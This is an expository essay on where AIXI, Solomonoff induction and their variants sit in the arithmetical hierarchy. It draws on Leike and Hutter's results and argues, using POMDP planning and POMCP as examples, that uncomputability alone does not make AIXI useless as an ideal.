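# What the uncomputability of AIXI does and does not say about practice

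## The arithmetical hierarchy, Solomonoff induction and AIXI

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent, proposed by Marcus Hutter in 2000. The agent assumes only that some program could generate its surroundings, learns from what it observes, and chooses the actions that promise the most reward. No computer can run it exactly. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) wrote that AIXI "cannot be approximated using finite computation", but they also constructed a slightly suboptimal version that is limit computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a sequence of guesses at its choices that eventually settles. These theorems don't show that AIXI is worthless as a guide to machines anyone could build, or that good approximations to it are within reach, though some readers have drawn one conclusion or the other.

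### Computable, lower semicomputable, limit computable

A function is computable if some program halts on every input with the right answer. Parity is computable because a program can read the last binary digit of any whole number, print "even" or "odd", and halt. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a program for a real-valued function takes a precision as a second input and halts with an answer within that precision.

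No program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program ever stops. But a program can keep a growing list of the programs that do halt. It runs program 1 for one step, then programs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then programs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on, adding each program to the list when it stops. Every halting program eventually gets onto the list, but a program that isn't on it yet may run forever or may just need more time. Let h be 1 for programs that halt and 0 for the rest. The list gives a lower bound on h for each program, which starts at 0 and rises to 1 if the program stops. In general, a function is lower semicomputable if some program produces ever better lower bounds that converge to its value, with no guarantee of how close they are at any stage.

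Limit computability drops the requirement that the approximations move in one direction. To guess whether another program halts, a program can first output "does not halt", then run the other program and switch to "halts" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, and from some point on it is correct. But if the other program runs forever, an observer can never tell from the guesses alone that "does not halt" is final.

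When the question is whether a program halts, the guess can change only from "no" to "yes". But if the question is whether exactly three of ten given programs halt, the guess starts at "no", changes to "yes" when a third program stops, and returns to "no" if a fourth does. For questions like this, no program can list exactly the cases where the answer is yes, or exactly the cases where it is no, but the guesses still settle. Leike and Hutter compare a program that makes such guesses to an anytime algorithm, which can be stopped at any moment and returns its best answer so far. After a long enough run the answer is close to correct, but in general no program can work out how long that is.

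### The levels of the hierarchy

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks sets of whole numbers by the logical form of their definitions. A set A is Σn if one can write membership in it as

k ∈ A ⟺ ∃k1 ∀k2 ∃k3 … S(k, k1, …, kn)

with n alternating quantifiers, "there exists" coming first, and with S a relation that a program can check. A set is Πn if its complement is Σn, which gives the same form with "for all" in front. A set is Δn if it is both Σn and Πn. The computable sets are exactly Δ1.

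Some examples from the behaviour of programs:

- "p halts" is Σ1: there exists a number of steps t after which p has stopped, and anyone can check a given t by running p that long.
- "p runs for ever" is Π1: for all t, p is still running after t steps.
- "p halts on every input" is Π2: for all inputs x there exists a t such that p, started on x, stops within t steps.
- "p halts on only finitely many inputs" is Σ2: there exists a bound b such that for all x beyond b and all t, p is still running on x after t steps.

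Two consecutive "for all" quantifiers count as one, because a single number can encode a pair. Only the alternations between "for all" and "there exists" matter, and each level strictly contains the ones below it.

Finding a formula of the right shape gives an upper bound on how hard a set is, and proving that the set is hard for some level gives a lower bound. A set A is Σn-hard if, for every set B in Σn, some computable function turns each question about membership in B into a question about membership in A with the same answer. Any device that decided A could then be used to decide every set in Σn.

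The levels can also be described in terms of machines. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether any given program halts. An ordinary computer connected to one can list the members of exactly the Σ2 sets. Σ3 requires an oracle for the Σ2 questions, and so on upwards, with each level corresponding to a machine that has an oracle for the level below (Post's theorem). Δ2 contains whatever a machine with a halting oracle can decide. Another standard theorem, the limit lemma, states that Δ2 is also exactly the class of functions that are computable in the limit, with no oracle. So an ordinary machine that can revise its answer any finite number of times can match an oracle machine that has to answer once. Leike and Hutter point out that an ordinary machine cannot compute anything above Δ2, even in the limit.

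Whole numbers can encode histories, actions and fractions, so the ranking also applies to the objects that matter for AIXI. To place a real-valued function f, Leike and Hutter use the set of pairs (x, q), with q a fraction, for which f(x) > q. If that set is Σ1, then f is lower semicomputable. Δ2 corresponds in the same way to limit computability, except when f(x) equals q exactly. Finitely many approximations cannot show that two numbers are exactly equal, and the same difficulty arises for AIXI whenever two of its actions are equally good.

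### Solomonoff's prior

AIXI's way of learning comes from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting sequences. An observer sees bits one at a time and must give a probability for the next one. Solomonoff's idea was to feed a universal computer with coin flips and ask how likely it is to print what the observer has seen. The resulting prior is

M(x) = ∑ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which the output U(p) begins with x.

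U is the reference machine, a universal Turing machine that writes its output bit by bit and never changes a bit it has written, and |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum includes a program p only if no shorter prefix of p already produces x, so that no sequence of coin flips counts twice.

Suppose some 20-bit program prints 010101… without end. Coin flips produce this program with probability 2^(−20), so M gives the first thousand bits of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−20), about one in a million. A thousand fair coin flips would produce those bits with probability 2^(−1000). The predicted probability that bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). The product of these predictions along the sequence is the probability M gives the whole stretch, which never falls below 2^(−20). Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability below one half, the product more than halves,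 so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the sequence runs.

M is lower semicomputable because we can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever some program p has finished printing x. The total climbs towards M(x), though nobody knows how much is still to come. Predictions are quotients of two such totals, and growth in the denominator lowers the quotient, so the approximations can move in both directions. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, proved that Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable but not lower semicomputable. With a lower semicomputable function, each approximation is no worse than the last. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, observes that limit computability does not guarantee even that.

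M also differs from an ordinary probability distribution, under which the probability of x equals the probability of x0 plus that of x1. M satisfies only an inequality:

M(x) ≥ M(x0) + M(x1).

A function of this kind, whose value for the empty string is at most 1, is a semimeasure. The missing mass belongs to programs that stop producing output. A program that prints 0110 and then loops forever without printing more adds to M(0110), but to neither M(01100) nor M(01101). Removing such programs would require knowing which ones never print again, and for some reference machines the mixture without them is not even limit computable. Solomonoff instead rescaled the mixture at every step so that the values for a string's two continuations sum to the value for the string. The rescaled version is a probability measure and is still limit computable, though no longer lower semicomputable.

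The definition of M uses semimeasures for a formal reason, which Sterkenburg explains through a simpler case. No program can list all the functions that are computable on every input. If one could list them as f1, f2, f3, ..., then g(n) = fn(n) + 1 would be computable but differ from every function on the list. This argument fails if we include programs that don't halt on some inputs, because fn(n) may then be undefined. A program can list this wider class, which contains a universal program that imitates all the others. Similarly, no program can list the computable measures, but one can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and a weighted sum over that list is itself a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M is such a sum, and choosing a reference machine amounts to choosing the weights.

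No computable predictor can eventually learn every computable sequence, as Solomonoff induction does. The argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it.

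### From prediction to action

AIXI puts a predictor of this kind inside an agent. In each cycle t, the agent takes an action a_t and receives a percept e_t, consisting of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and network packets, whose observations are sensor data, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal. The history is the complete record of actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a function from histories to actions. Most work on reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant about the past, and often that the agent can recover from its mistakes. AIXI's setting makes neither assumption, so an environment may contain traps that the agent cannot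 escape.

An environment ν assigns probabilities ν(e1…et ‖ a1…at) to percepts, given the actions, with the restriction that percepts cannot depend on later actions. Hutter's hypothesis class contains every environment that is lower semicomputable, semimeasures included. The universal mixture ξ plays the part that M plays in pure prediction:

ξ(e1…et ‖ a1…at) = ∑ w(ν) · ν(e1…et ‖ a1…at), summed over all environments ν in the class.

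The weights w(ν) are positive and add up to at most 1. They depend on the reference machine, which gives more weight to environments with short programs. Conditioning ξ on the history updates the weights, so learning needs no separate mechanism. Suppose environment A starts with weight 1/8 and environment B with 1/1024. Ten percepts then arrive, each of which A gave probability 1/2 and B predicted with certainty. Before normalisation, A's weight falls to 1/8 × 1/1024 and B's stays at 1/1024, so B now outweighs A eight to one.

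What remains is to choose an action. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of m cycles, AIXI's choice in cycle t is

a_t = argmax over a_t of ∑ over e_t … max over a_m of ∑ over e_m of (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e1…em ‖ a1…am).

This operation is called expectimax. For every history that could precede the last cycle, it computes the expected reward of each action and keeps the highest. It then steps back a cycle and repeats, using the values just found, until it reaches the present. Chess programs search a game tree in much the same way, except that they assume the opponent's best reply where expectimax averages over percepts. With two actions and two possible percepts, a plan ten cycles deep has 4^10 branches, a little over a million, and a plan a hundred cycles deep has about 10^60. Planning at that depth would be infeasible even if the probabilities ξ were already known.

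Without a fixed lifetime the sum of rewards may be infinite, so one multiplies the reward in cycle t by a discount γ_t, choosing the discounts so that their sum is finite. The usual choice is geometric, γ_t = γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the next 459 cycles carry 99% of the total weight, and later rewards can hardly affect the agent's choice. Semimeasures complicate this, because an environment that loses probability mass is in effect one that may end. Hutter's original formula for the infinite horizon includes only futures that go on forever. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a recursive formula that includes every reward the agent actually receives, and their limit-computable version of AIXI depends on that change.

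The limit-computability result also depends on allowing ε-optimal policies, meaning policies whose expected value after every history is within ε of the best possible. Leike and Hutter's upper bounds for exactly optimal policies are higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

The theory so far treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on, which affects it only through percepts. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) keep the Solomonoff prior but define it over whole universes that contain the agent, and they suggest that the result could set a gold standard for multi-agent learning. Researchers therefore still use the ideal as a starting point for new theory.

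### What the theory guarantees

The strongest results in AIXI's favour concern learning. By construction, AIXI maximises expected reward under ξ. The assumption that ξ includes the true environment is relatively weak. Leike notes that current physical theories are computable and that most if not all AI problems fit the framework. Under that assumption, AIXI's estimate of how well its own policy will do converges, with probability 1, to how well the policy actually does. Solomonoff's predictor has sharper guarantees. Its probabilities converge to the true ones on data from any computable source. If a predictor that knew the source from the start would make E errors, Solomonoff's makes at most E plus a term of order √E. On a deterministic computable sequence, its number of errors is at most the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, up to a constant. Changing the reference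 machine shifts that bound by a constant, so prediction works in the long run for every choice of machine, but the constant can be large enough to rule out any guarantee over a fixed finite stretch.

Nothing comparable holds for action, because AIXI may never learn the consequences of actions it does not try. Leike proved that some reference machines, and so some priors, can make this ignorance permanent. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a poor policy gets every third bit right. Some priors make AIXI expect so little from deviating from this policy that it follows it indefinitely, with an average reward of 1/3 where random guessing would average 1/2. An AIXI that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem and does succeed at sequence prediction. An older argument for AIXI was that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as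 well in every environment and better in some. Leike showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property does not distinguish AIXI. He concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of prior.

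## Where AIXI and its variants sit in the hierarchy, and what was proved

Leike and Hutter merged their two 2015 papers into a journal article published in 2018, the manuscript of which is Leike and Hutter (2017), *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*. The journal version and Leike's thesis define the agent's value differently from Hutter's original definition, but any function treated in more than one version has the same place in the hierarchy in each.

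The name AIXI covers several functions here. The agent can have a fixed lifetime or a discounted infinite future, and its policy can be exactly optimal or ε-optimal. With an infinite future, value has two definitions, "recursive" and "iterative", which differ for environments that may end. The table also includes AIMU, an agent that knows its environment from the start, for computable environments that never end. "Machine" means the reference machine.

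| Function | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior M | Σ1 (lower semicomputable) | not computable, every machine |
| Solomonoff's predictions M(xb)/M(x) | Δ2 (limit computable) | not lower semicomputable, every machine |
| AIMU, exact | Δ2 | none given |
| AIMU, ε-optimal | Δ1 (computable) | none needed |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime, exact | Δ3 | not computable, every machine; Σ1-hard, some machine |
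| AIXI, fixed lifetime, ε-optimal | Δ2 | Σ1-hard, some machine |
| AIXI, discounted, recursive, exact | Δ3 | not computable, every machine; Σ1-hard, some machine |
| AIXI, discounted, recursive, ε-optimal | Δ2 | Σ1-hard, some machine |
| AIXI, discounted, iterative, exact | Δ4 | not computable, every machine; Π2-hard, some machine |
| AIXI, discounted, iterative, ε-optimal | Δ3 | Π2-hard, some machine |

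### Ties between actions

AIMU is the simplest agent to place in the hierarchy. If an environment never ends, its probabilities for all percept sequences of a given length add up to 1. If the environment is also lower semicomputable, a program can produce rising lower bounds that converge to these probabilities. Once the bounds add up to 0.999, each is within 0.001 of the true value. The same works for any precision, so the environment is computable. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so a program can also compute the value of each action to any precision.

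A program that can compute the value of each action to any precision still can't always tell which action is better. If the values of actions α and β agree to a thousand digits, they may differ at the next digit or be exactly equal. If the agent must take α in a tie and the better action otherwise, a program can guess α and switch to β if it finds that β's value is higher. The guess changes at most once, so exact AIMU is limit computable.

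An ε-optimal agent can compute the values to within a small tolerance and take the action with the higher estimate, so it doesn't need to detect ties. The chosen action may not be the best, but its value is close to the best, and with tight enough tolerances the agent's total future loss stays below ε. Therefore ε-optimal AIMU is computable.

### Dividing by the probability of the past

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it uses the mixture ξ, which is only lower semicomputable. To predict what follows a given history, it has to divide by the probability of that history, as Solomonoff's predictor does. Suppose the programs found so far contribute 1/16 to M(x1) and 1/8 to M(x), so the estimated probability of a 1 after x is 0.5. If a program of weight 1/8 is then found that prints x followed by 0, the total for M(x) rises to 1/4 and the estimate falls to 0.25. A further program of weight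 1/16 that prints x followed by 1 raises the estimate to 0.4. Both totals converge and M(x) is positive, so the quotient converges too, but no estimate along the way is a reliable bound on the limit.

No algorithm can compute rising lower bounds that converge to the predictions, and Leike and Hutter credit Sterkenburg with a short proof. Suppose such an algorithm existed. Then we could build a sequence in stages, at each stage searching for a continuation after which the predictor gives 0 a probability above one half, and then appending a 1. The search always succeeds, because after a long enough run of 0s the predictor gives another 0 a probability close to 1, and a lower bound above one half confirms this in finite time. The resulting sequence is computable, so Solomonoff's predictor must eventually give every next bit a probability close to 1. But it gives each of the infinitely many appended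 1s a probability below one half, which is a contradiction.

The value of an action for AIXI is also a quotient. The numerator sums discounted rewards, weighted by the probability under ξ of the histories that contain them, and the denominator contains the probability of the history so far. A program can approximate both from below, so the value is limit computable, one level higher than for AIMU.

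Ties add a further level. When a program could compute the values to any precision, one visible difference was enough to settle the comparison. Now both estimates can move up and down. If the true values are equal, each estimate may overtake the other infinitely often, so a program that always picks the current leader may never settle. "α is worth more than β" is a Σ2 statement because it is true exactly when there exist a gap and a stage such that, at all later stages, α's estimate exceeds β's by at least that gap. Its negation, "β is worth at least as much as α", is Π2. The rule for choosing an action combines statements of both kinds, which puts the exact policy in Δ3.

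Settling for ε-optimal actions brings the policy back down to limit computable. A machine with a halting oracle can compute limit-computable values to any tolerance, so it can choose a nearly best action. By the limit lemma, an ordinary machine can then converge to the same choice by revising its guesses. Leike and Hutter point out that ε can shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate, and the policy remains limit computable while its value approaches the optimum.

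The role of ties is clearest in their proof that an exactly optimal policy can be Π2-hard. The proof uses a specially built environment in which the observations sometimes spell out a number n and the agent then chooses between two actions. Action β gives reward 1 forever. Action α gives the same if program n halts on every input and less otherwise, so whether the two actions tie is a Π2 question. An optimal agent that breaks ties in favor of α picks α exactly when program n halts on every input, which makes its policy Π2-hard. But always taking β is also optimal in this environment, and a one-line program can compute that policy, so the hardness comes from the tie-breaking rule.

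### Futures that end

ξ is a semimeasure, and the usual reading of its missing probability is that the environment may end. The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability that the environment lasts long enough to deliver it, and adds up the results. The iterative definition, which Hutter used originally, fixes a horizon m and adds up the rewards of each history up to m. It then multiplies the sum by the probability that the whole history occurs, and lets m grow to infinity. A history that ends at some point has probability zero beyond that point, so in the limit the rewards collected along it count for nothing.

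Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment that ends after action α, which gives a reward of 1, but continues forever after action β, which gives a reward of, say, 0.01 and nothing more. Ignoring the constant that normalises the discounts, the recursive value of α is 1 and that of β is 0.01. The iterative value of α is 0, so the iterative agent takes β and forgoes 99% of the available reward. Hutter's iterative definition is a natural extension of game-tree search, in which games don't stop without a result. It fails to maximise expected reward only because semimeasures allow the environment to end.

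The iterative value is also harder to compute. The recursive sum can only rise as the horizon grows, because none of the new terms are negative. A program can therefore lengthen the horizon and improve its lower bounds on ξ at the same time, which gives a single rising approximation. The iterative sum can fall when the horizon grows, because an environment that has given rewards for a million cycles may end in the next one. To show that the iterative value is below some number q, one needs a horizon such that the estimate stays below q for all longer horizons and all later stages of the approximation. This is a Σ2 statement. The iterative value is therefore not limit computable in general, and the policies based on it are one level higher in the hierarchy than the recursive ones. With a fixed lifetime there is no limit to take, so the two definitions lead to the same placements.

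This extra level reflects questions the iterative agent has to answer. Suppose that after action β the environment runs some program on input 1, then on input 2, and so on. It gives reward 1 per cycle as long as the program keeps halting, and it ends at the first failure. Under the iterative definition, β is worth 1 if the program halts on every input and 0 otherwise, so even an approximately optimal agent has to settle a Π2 question. Under the recursive definition, if the first failure is on input 1,000 and γ = 0.99, β is worth about 0.99996, compared with 1 for a program that never fails. An ε-optimal agent can ignore that difference.

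An ε-optimal agent's place in the hierarchy therefore depends on how value is defined. With the same prior, environments and infinite horizon, the recursive definition gives a limit-computable ε-optimal agent, but on some machines the other definition gives one that is not limit computable. Leike and Hutter chose the recursive definition largely because they require any ideal agent to be limit computable.

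Other choices that look like technicalities matter as well:

- Rewards must not be negative, or the recursive sum may fall as the horizon grows. For an environment that never ends, adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the restriction is harmless there. If the environment may end, it isn't.
- An environment can be defined as a function that gives the probability of a whole percept sequence, or as one that gives the probability of the next percept. Leike notes that if one requires only the second function to be lower semicomputable, the mixture over all environments is no longer lower semicomputable, and the upper bounds for AIXI depend on that property.
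- Knowledge-seeking agents maximise what they learn about the environment, measured as entropy or information gain, where AIXI maximises reward. With a finite horizon they have the same upper bounds as recursive AIXI. With a discounted infinite horizon the known bounds are one level higher, because entropy, unlike a sum of non-negative rewards, can decrease as the horizon grows.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, treat the missing probability in a third way, as ignorance about what comes next, and value a policy by the worst continuation consistent with ξ. In one of their examples, action 1 always gives reward 1, and action 2 gives reward 2 but ends the interaction with probability one half each time. The discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1 under all three definitions. Always taking action 2 is worth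 0 on the iterative definition, 2/3 on the recursive one and 4/3 on the third, so only an agent using the third would choose it. The third value is 4/3 because the smallest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation still gives 1 per cycle.

Wyeth and Hutter proved that under their reading, the agent's value at the start of its life is lower semicomputable for a wide class of goals, as long as no outcome has negative utility. The ordinary value, which treats missing probability as an ending, is not lower semicomputable in general when rewards can be negative. If rewards are non-negative and can be zero, the two values are equal. They add that this doesn't directly improve the placement of ε-optimal AIXI in the hierarchy, since Leike and Hutter's proof needs only a limit-computable value.

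### No AIXI is computable

The upper bounds limit how hard the agents are to compute. The basic lower bound is that no program computes an exactly optimal policy for AIXI, and the proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program computes such a policy π. Then we can build an environment μ that runs this program alongside the agent and gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what π would do. From the first deviation on, μ gives reward 1 in every cycle, whatever the agent does.

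Because π is computable, so is μ, and AIXI's mixture ξ includes μ with some positive weight w(μ). If AIXI follows π in μ, it gets no reward. Its estimate of how well its own policy will do converges to the truth, so the estimate falls towards 0 and is below w(μ) after enough cycles.

At that point, μ has predicted the whole history with certainty, so its weight has not gone down, and may have gone up as other environments' predictions failed. If μ is the true environment, deviating gives reward 1 forever, so deviating is worth at least w(μ). If w(μ) is 1/1000 and AIXI's estimate for continuing with π has fallen to 1/2000, then deviating is worth at least twice as much as continuing. So π was not optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

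The argument resembles Putnam's construction of a sequence that a given computable predictor never learns. In both cases, a computable opponent can simulate the computable method and exploit it. The proof applies to both fixed lifetimes and discounting, and to both the iterative and recursive values. It also applies to every reference machine, because every universal machine gives every computable environment positive weight.

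The argument shows that any given computable policy falls short of the optimum, at some point in its adversarial environment μ, by nearly w(μ) or more, where w(μ) is the environment's weight. But if the policy has a long program, so does μ, and w(μ) may be far smaller than ε. So for a fixed ε, the argument doesn't rule out a computable ε-optimal policy.

### Bounds that depend on the reference machine

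To get a lower bound for ε-optimal policies, Leike and Hutter built a special reference machine. They start with an ordinary mixture ξ and define an environment ν that imitates ξ until the observations consist of a run of 1s followed by a 0. The length of the run encodes a number n. If the agent then takes action α, it gets reward 1/2 in every later cycle. If it takes β, it gets reward 1 in every later cycle provided that program n halts, and otherwise the environment ends. This environment is lower semicomputable because a program can run program n and assign probability to the rewards after β once program n halts, without having to establish that program n runs forever when it doesn't halt.

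They then define a new mixture

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ.

ξ′ still contains every environment with positive weight, so it counts as a universal mixture and corresponds to some universal machine. If program n halts, β beats α by at least

½ · 1 − ½ · ½ − ⅛ = ⅛,

where the last term allows for the possibility that everything else in the mixture favours α as strongly as it can. If program n never halts, then by the same calculation α beats β by at least ⅛. With ε = 1/9, which is less than ⅛, every ε-optimal policy must take β exactly when program n halts. Anyone who could compute the policy could solve the halting problem, so the policy is Σ1-hard.

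The construction depends on the large weight given to ν. On an ordinary reference machine, ν may have a weight of only one in a trillion, and the rest of the mixture could then easily determine which action is better. Leike and Hutter left open whether the bound holds for every universal machine. The proof that the iterative agent is Π2-hard uses the same kind of machine but replaces the test for a single halting program with an unending series of tests.

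The choice of machine can also make the problem trivial. Leike proved that for any fixed finite horizon there are priors under which every policy is optimal, so an agent with such a prior can choose optimally without difficult computation.

The statement "AIXI is not limit computable" appears in the abstracts of both the 2015 paper and the journal version. The table supports it for the discounted agent with the iterative value, on a specially built machine where even an ε-optimal policy is Π2-hard and therefore not limit computable. For the recursive agent, the upper bound for the exact policy is Δ3 and the lower bound is Σ1-hardness. These bounds leave open whether exact recursive AIXI is limit computable, because the halting problem is also Σ1-hard and is limit computable.

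Leike and Hutter explain the statement by the difficulty of detecting ties, which is why their method gives Δ3 and no better. They prove that detecting ties can force a policy above Δ2, but only for the environment in which α and β tie if program n halts on every input. That environment is not a universal mixture, so the result applies to an agent that knows it is in that environment, not to AIXI. In the 2015 abstract they promised upper "and corresponding lower bounds", which they changed to "in most cases corresponding lower bounds" in the journal version.

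### A function on infinitely many histories

All these results classify a policy as a single function defined on every possible history of every length. A policy for one fixed lifetime is a much smaller object. An agent with two actions and two possible percepts that lives for three cycles has to act after 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 different histories, so it has 2^21 possible policies, about two million. At least one of them is optimal, and a trivial program can store it in 21 bits and look up the right action. For a lifetime of ten cycles, the table has 349,525 bits, or about 44 kilobytes.

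Leike and Hutter point out that for any fixed lifetime m, the optimal policy is a finite table and so is computable. Computability requires only that a suitable program exists, and one of the two million programs for the three-cycle agent is suitable even if nobody can identify it. Leike and Hutter therefore classify the function that takes m as input and returns an optimal policy for that lifetime, since this function could fail to be computable. They prove that no single program computes it for all m.

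With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a policy that follows the optimal table for the first 459 cycles and then repeats one action forever loses at most 0.01 in recursive value, measured from the start of its life. This policy is computable on every reference machine, although its table would have about 10^276 entries. It isn't ε-optimal in Leike and Hutter's sense, because their definition requires the policy to be within ε of the best after every history, however long. Their hardness proofs depend on long histories. On the machine with ε = 1/9, the agent faces the question about program n after about n cycles, so in any fixed number of cycles it faces the question for only finitely many programs.

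Any function, whatever its level in the hierarchy, is computable when restricted to finitely many inputs, because a program can contain the answers as a list. For example, some string of 1,000 bits correctly records which of the first 1,000 programs halt, and some short program prints it. Such a string exists for every N, but no single program can produce the right one for each N it is given.

A finite part of a function also does not determine its level in the hierarchy. Suppose we take a Π2-hard policy and change it to always take action α on histories shorter than a billion cycles. The new policy is still Π2-hard, because it differs from the original on only finitely many histories. On those short histories, it matches the computable policy that always takes α.

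## The argument that AIXI is worthless because it is uncomputable

Everyone agrees that no computer can run AIXI. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* calls incomputability the model's "major drawback". In online debates about AI, people often cite it as a reason to ignore AIXI altogether. One commenter dismissed AIXI as an empty formalism because physics limits how much any computer can do. Another wrote that uncomputable "for now, means useless", and challenged AIXI's defenders to name a working system based on it. The same commenter argued that intelligence is useful, so anyone who invents a maximally intelligent being and finds it useless must have made a mistake.

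Written out, the argument is:

1. No program computes what AIXI would do after every history.
2. So nobody can build a machine that always acts exactly as AIXI would.
3. So AIXI is of no use to people who build machines.

The first line is a theorem. The second follows from it if real machines can do only what programs can do. But the third doesn't follow from the second unless we assume that a specification is useful only if a machine can execute it as written. The commenters don't state this premise, and it is hard to believe.

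Perfect chess, for example, has an exact definition, which works backwards from the positions where the game is over and assigns each earlier position the best result available to the player whose turn it is. A short program could do this and would eventually halt, but chess has something like 10^44 legal positions, and no computer will ever visit them all. If the missing premise were true, this definition would be useless, but the classic design for a chess program comes straight from it. Such a program searches a few moves ahead, then uses an estimate of who is winning in place of the rest of the game.

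Chess is also a reply to the commenter who suspected a mistake. A perfect player is by definition as strong as a player can be, even though nobody can run one. The quality of a player's choices is separate from the amount of computation needed to find them.

An uncomputable problem may also have many easy cases, since uncomputability means only that no single program handles every case. The halting problem is uncomputable, but a program that prints "hello" and stops clearly halts. Approximating AIXI may well take an impractical amount of computation, but this needs separate evidence. Another commenter claimed that uncomputability usually indicates a barrier even to approximation. Solomonoff's prior M is a counterexample, since it is uncomputable but a program can approximate it from below.

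### Planning with hidden information

Perfect chess, unlike AIXI, is computable, so a closer test of the missing premise is a problem that no program can solve exactly but that people still write software for.

Planning with hidden information is such a problem. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The world is in one of finitely many states, and each action changes the state with known probabilities and brings a reward, but the agent sees only a noisy signal of the state. Suppose a robot has to open one of two doors, with its charger behind one and a staircase behind the other. It can listen before it chooses, and each time it listens, the sound indicates the charger's door with probability 0.85. The robot starts by giving each door a probability of 0.5. After one reading it gives the indicated door a probability of 0.85, and after two that agree,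 about 0.97. These probabilities, called the robot's belief, are all it needs to remember from its past. But there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the robot may go on acting indefinitely.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that no program can decide, for every POMDP with an infinite horizon, whether some policy is worth more than a given threshold. Their proof starts from a known result about machines that have finitely many states and move between them at random as they read a string of letters. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with a probability above a given threshold. An agent that receives no informative signals is in effect choosing a string, with each action as a letter, so a general planning method would answer the undecidable question. Leike and Hutter cite the 1999 result as background to their own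 hardness proofs.

The problem becomes computable if we both discount future rewards and accept a small error. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after the next 90 cycles carries less than 1% of the total weight, so a program can ignore it and calculate the best achievable value to within 1%. It remains undecidable whether the best value exceeds a threshold that it might equal exactly, and ties between two actions cause the same difficulty. Leike and Hutter cut off the distant future in the same way to prove that ε-optimal AIMU is computable for any computable environment that never ends. Accepting an error is not enough without discounting. Madani and his co-authors showed that even a rough approximation of the best chance of reaching a goal is then undecidable, because success may come arbitrarily late.

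The relaxed problem is computable but still far too large for brute force, because the number of branches in a plan grows exponentially with its depth, as it does for AIXI. Even for plans of limited length, the threshold question is PSPACE-complete, and every known method for solving it can take exponential time in the worst case.

*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (David Silver and Joel Veness, 2010) introduced a planner, POMCP, that also gives up the worst-case guarantee. POMCP keeps a collection of guesses at the hidden state, all consistent with what the agent has seen. To choose an action, it picks one guess at random, simulates the world forward from there, adds up the discounted rewards, and repeats this many times. For the next few cycles it records how well each action has done on average, and favours actions with high averages or few trials. Further ahead it plays at random.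 It then takes the action with the best average, receives a real signal, and keeps only the guesses whose simulations produced the same signal.

Sampling helps because its accuracy doesn't depend directly on the size of the world. For a fixed way of playing, the average of 10,000 simulated results between 0 and 1 has a standard error of at most 0.005, whether the world has a hundred states or 10^50. Silver and Veness tested POMCP on a version of Battleship with about 10^18 states and a version of Pac-Man, with hidden information, that has about 10^56. They reported that it was the first general-purpose planner to do well on problems of that size. They also proved that its choices approach the best ones as the number of simulations grows, provided its guesses about the current state represent the true belief.

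People have built useful software for a problem that no program can solve exactly, so the missing premise is false. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the limits from complexity theory are often worst-case bounds, and that approximate methods often do well with far less computation.

The same approach may not work for AIXI. POMCP is given a simulator of its world, while AIXI has to learn which world it is in. The two relaxations that make POMDP planning computable make AIXI only limit computable, and on some reference machines they provably can't make it computable. Anyone who wants a running program has to make a further simplification, such as restricting the set of environments the agent considers.

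### Leike and Hutter's criterion

The example of POMDPs does not refute a weaker premise, that it must be possible to approximate an ideal even though nobody needs to execute it exactly. Leike and Hutter posit a precise version of this premise, that any ideal for a perfect agent has to be limit computable, and that a model that is not would be "useless to guide practical research".

Leike and Hutter's reason is that an ordinary program's guesses at a function's value can settle on the right answer for every input only if the function is limit computable. In the journal version, they write that a theoretical solution to the learning problem is useless unless one can approximate it "in practice, i.e., by a regular Turing machine".

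The "i.e." equates "in practice" with what a Turing machine can compute. But a Turing machine has unlimited time and memory, so this includes computations that would outlast the sun. Computability might still be a necessary condition for practical use, so the claim to test is that an uncomputable ideal can't guide anyone.

The history of AIXI gives some evidence against this. In 2011 Veness and colleagues published MC-AIXI, a program derived from AIXI that learned to play small games. Leike and Hutter mention the "impressive applications" that AIXI has inspired. Hutter still described AIXI as "only limit-computable" in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), and Leike and Hutter's placements followed in 2015. So researchers took guidance from AIXI before anyone had established whether it met the criterion.

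I don't think this settles the matter, because people can benefit from a property without knowing about it. A planner that looks a fixed number of cycles ahead also resembles the agent with a fixed lifetime, whose ε-optimal version is limit computable. MC-AIXI may therefore be based on a definition that passes the test.

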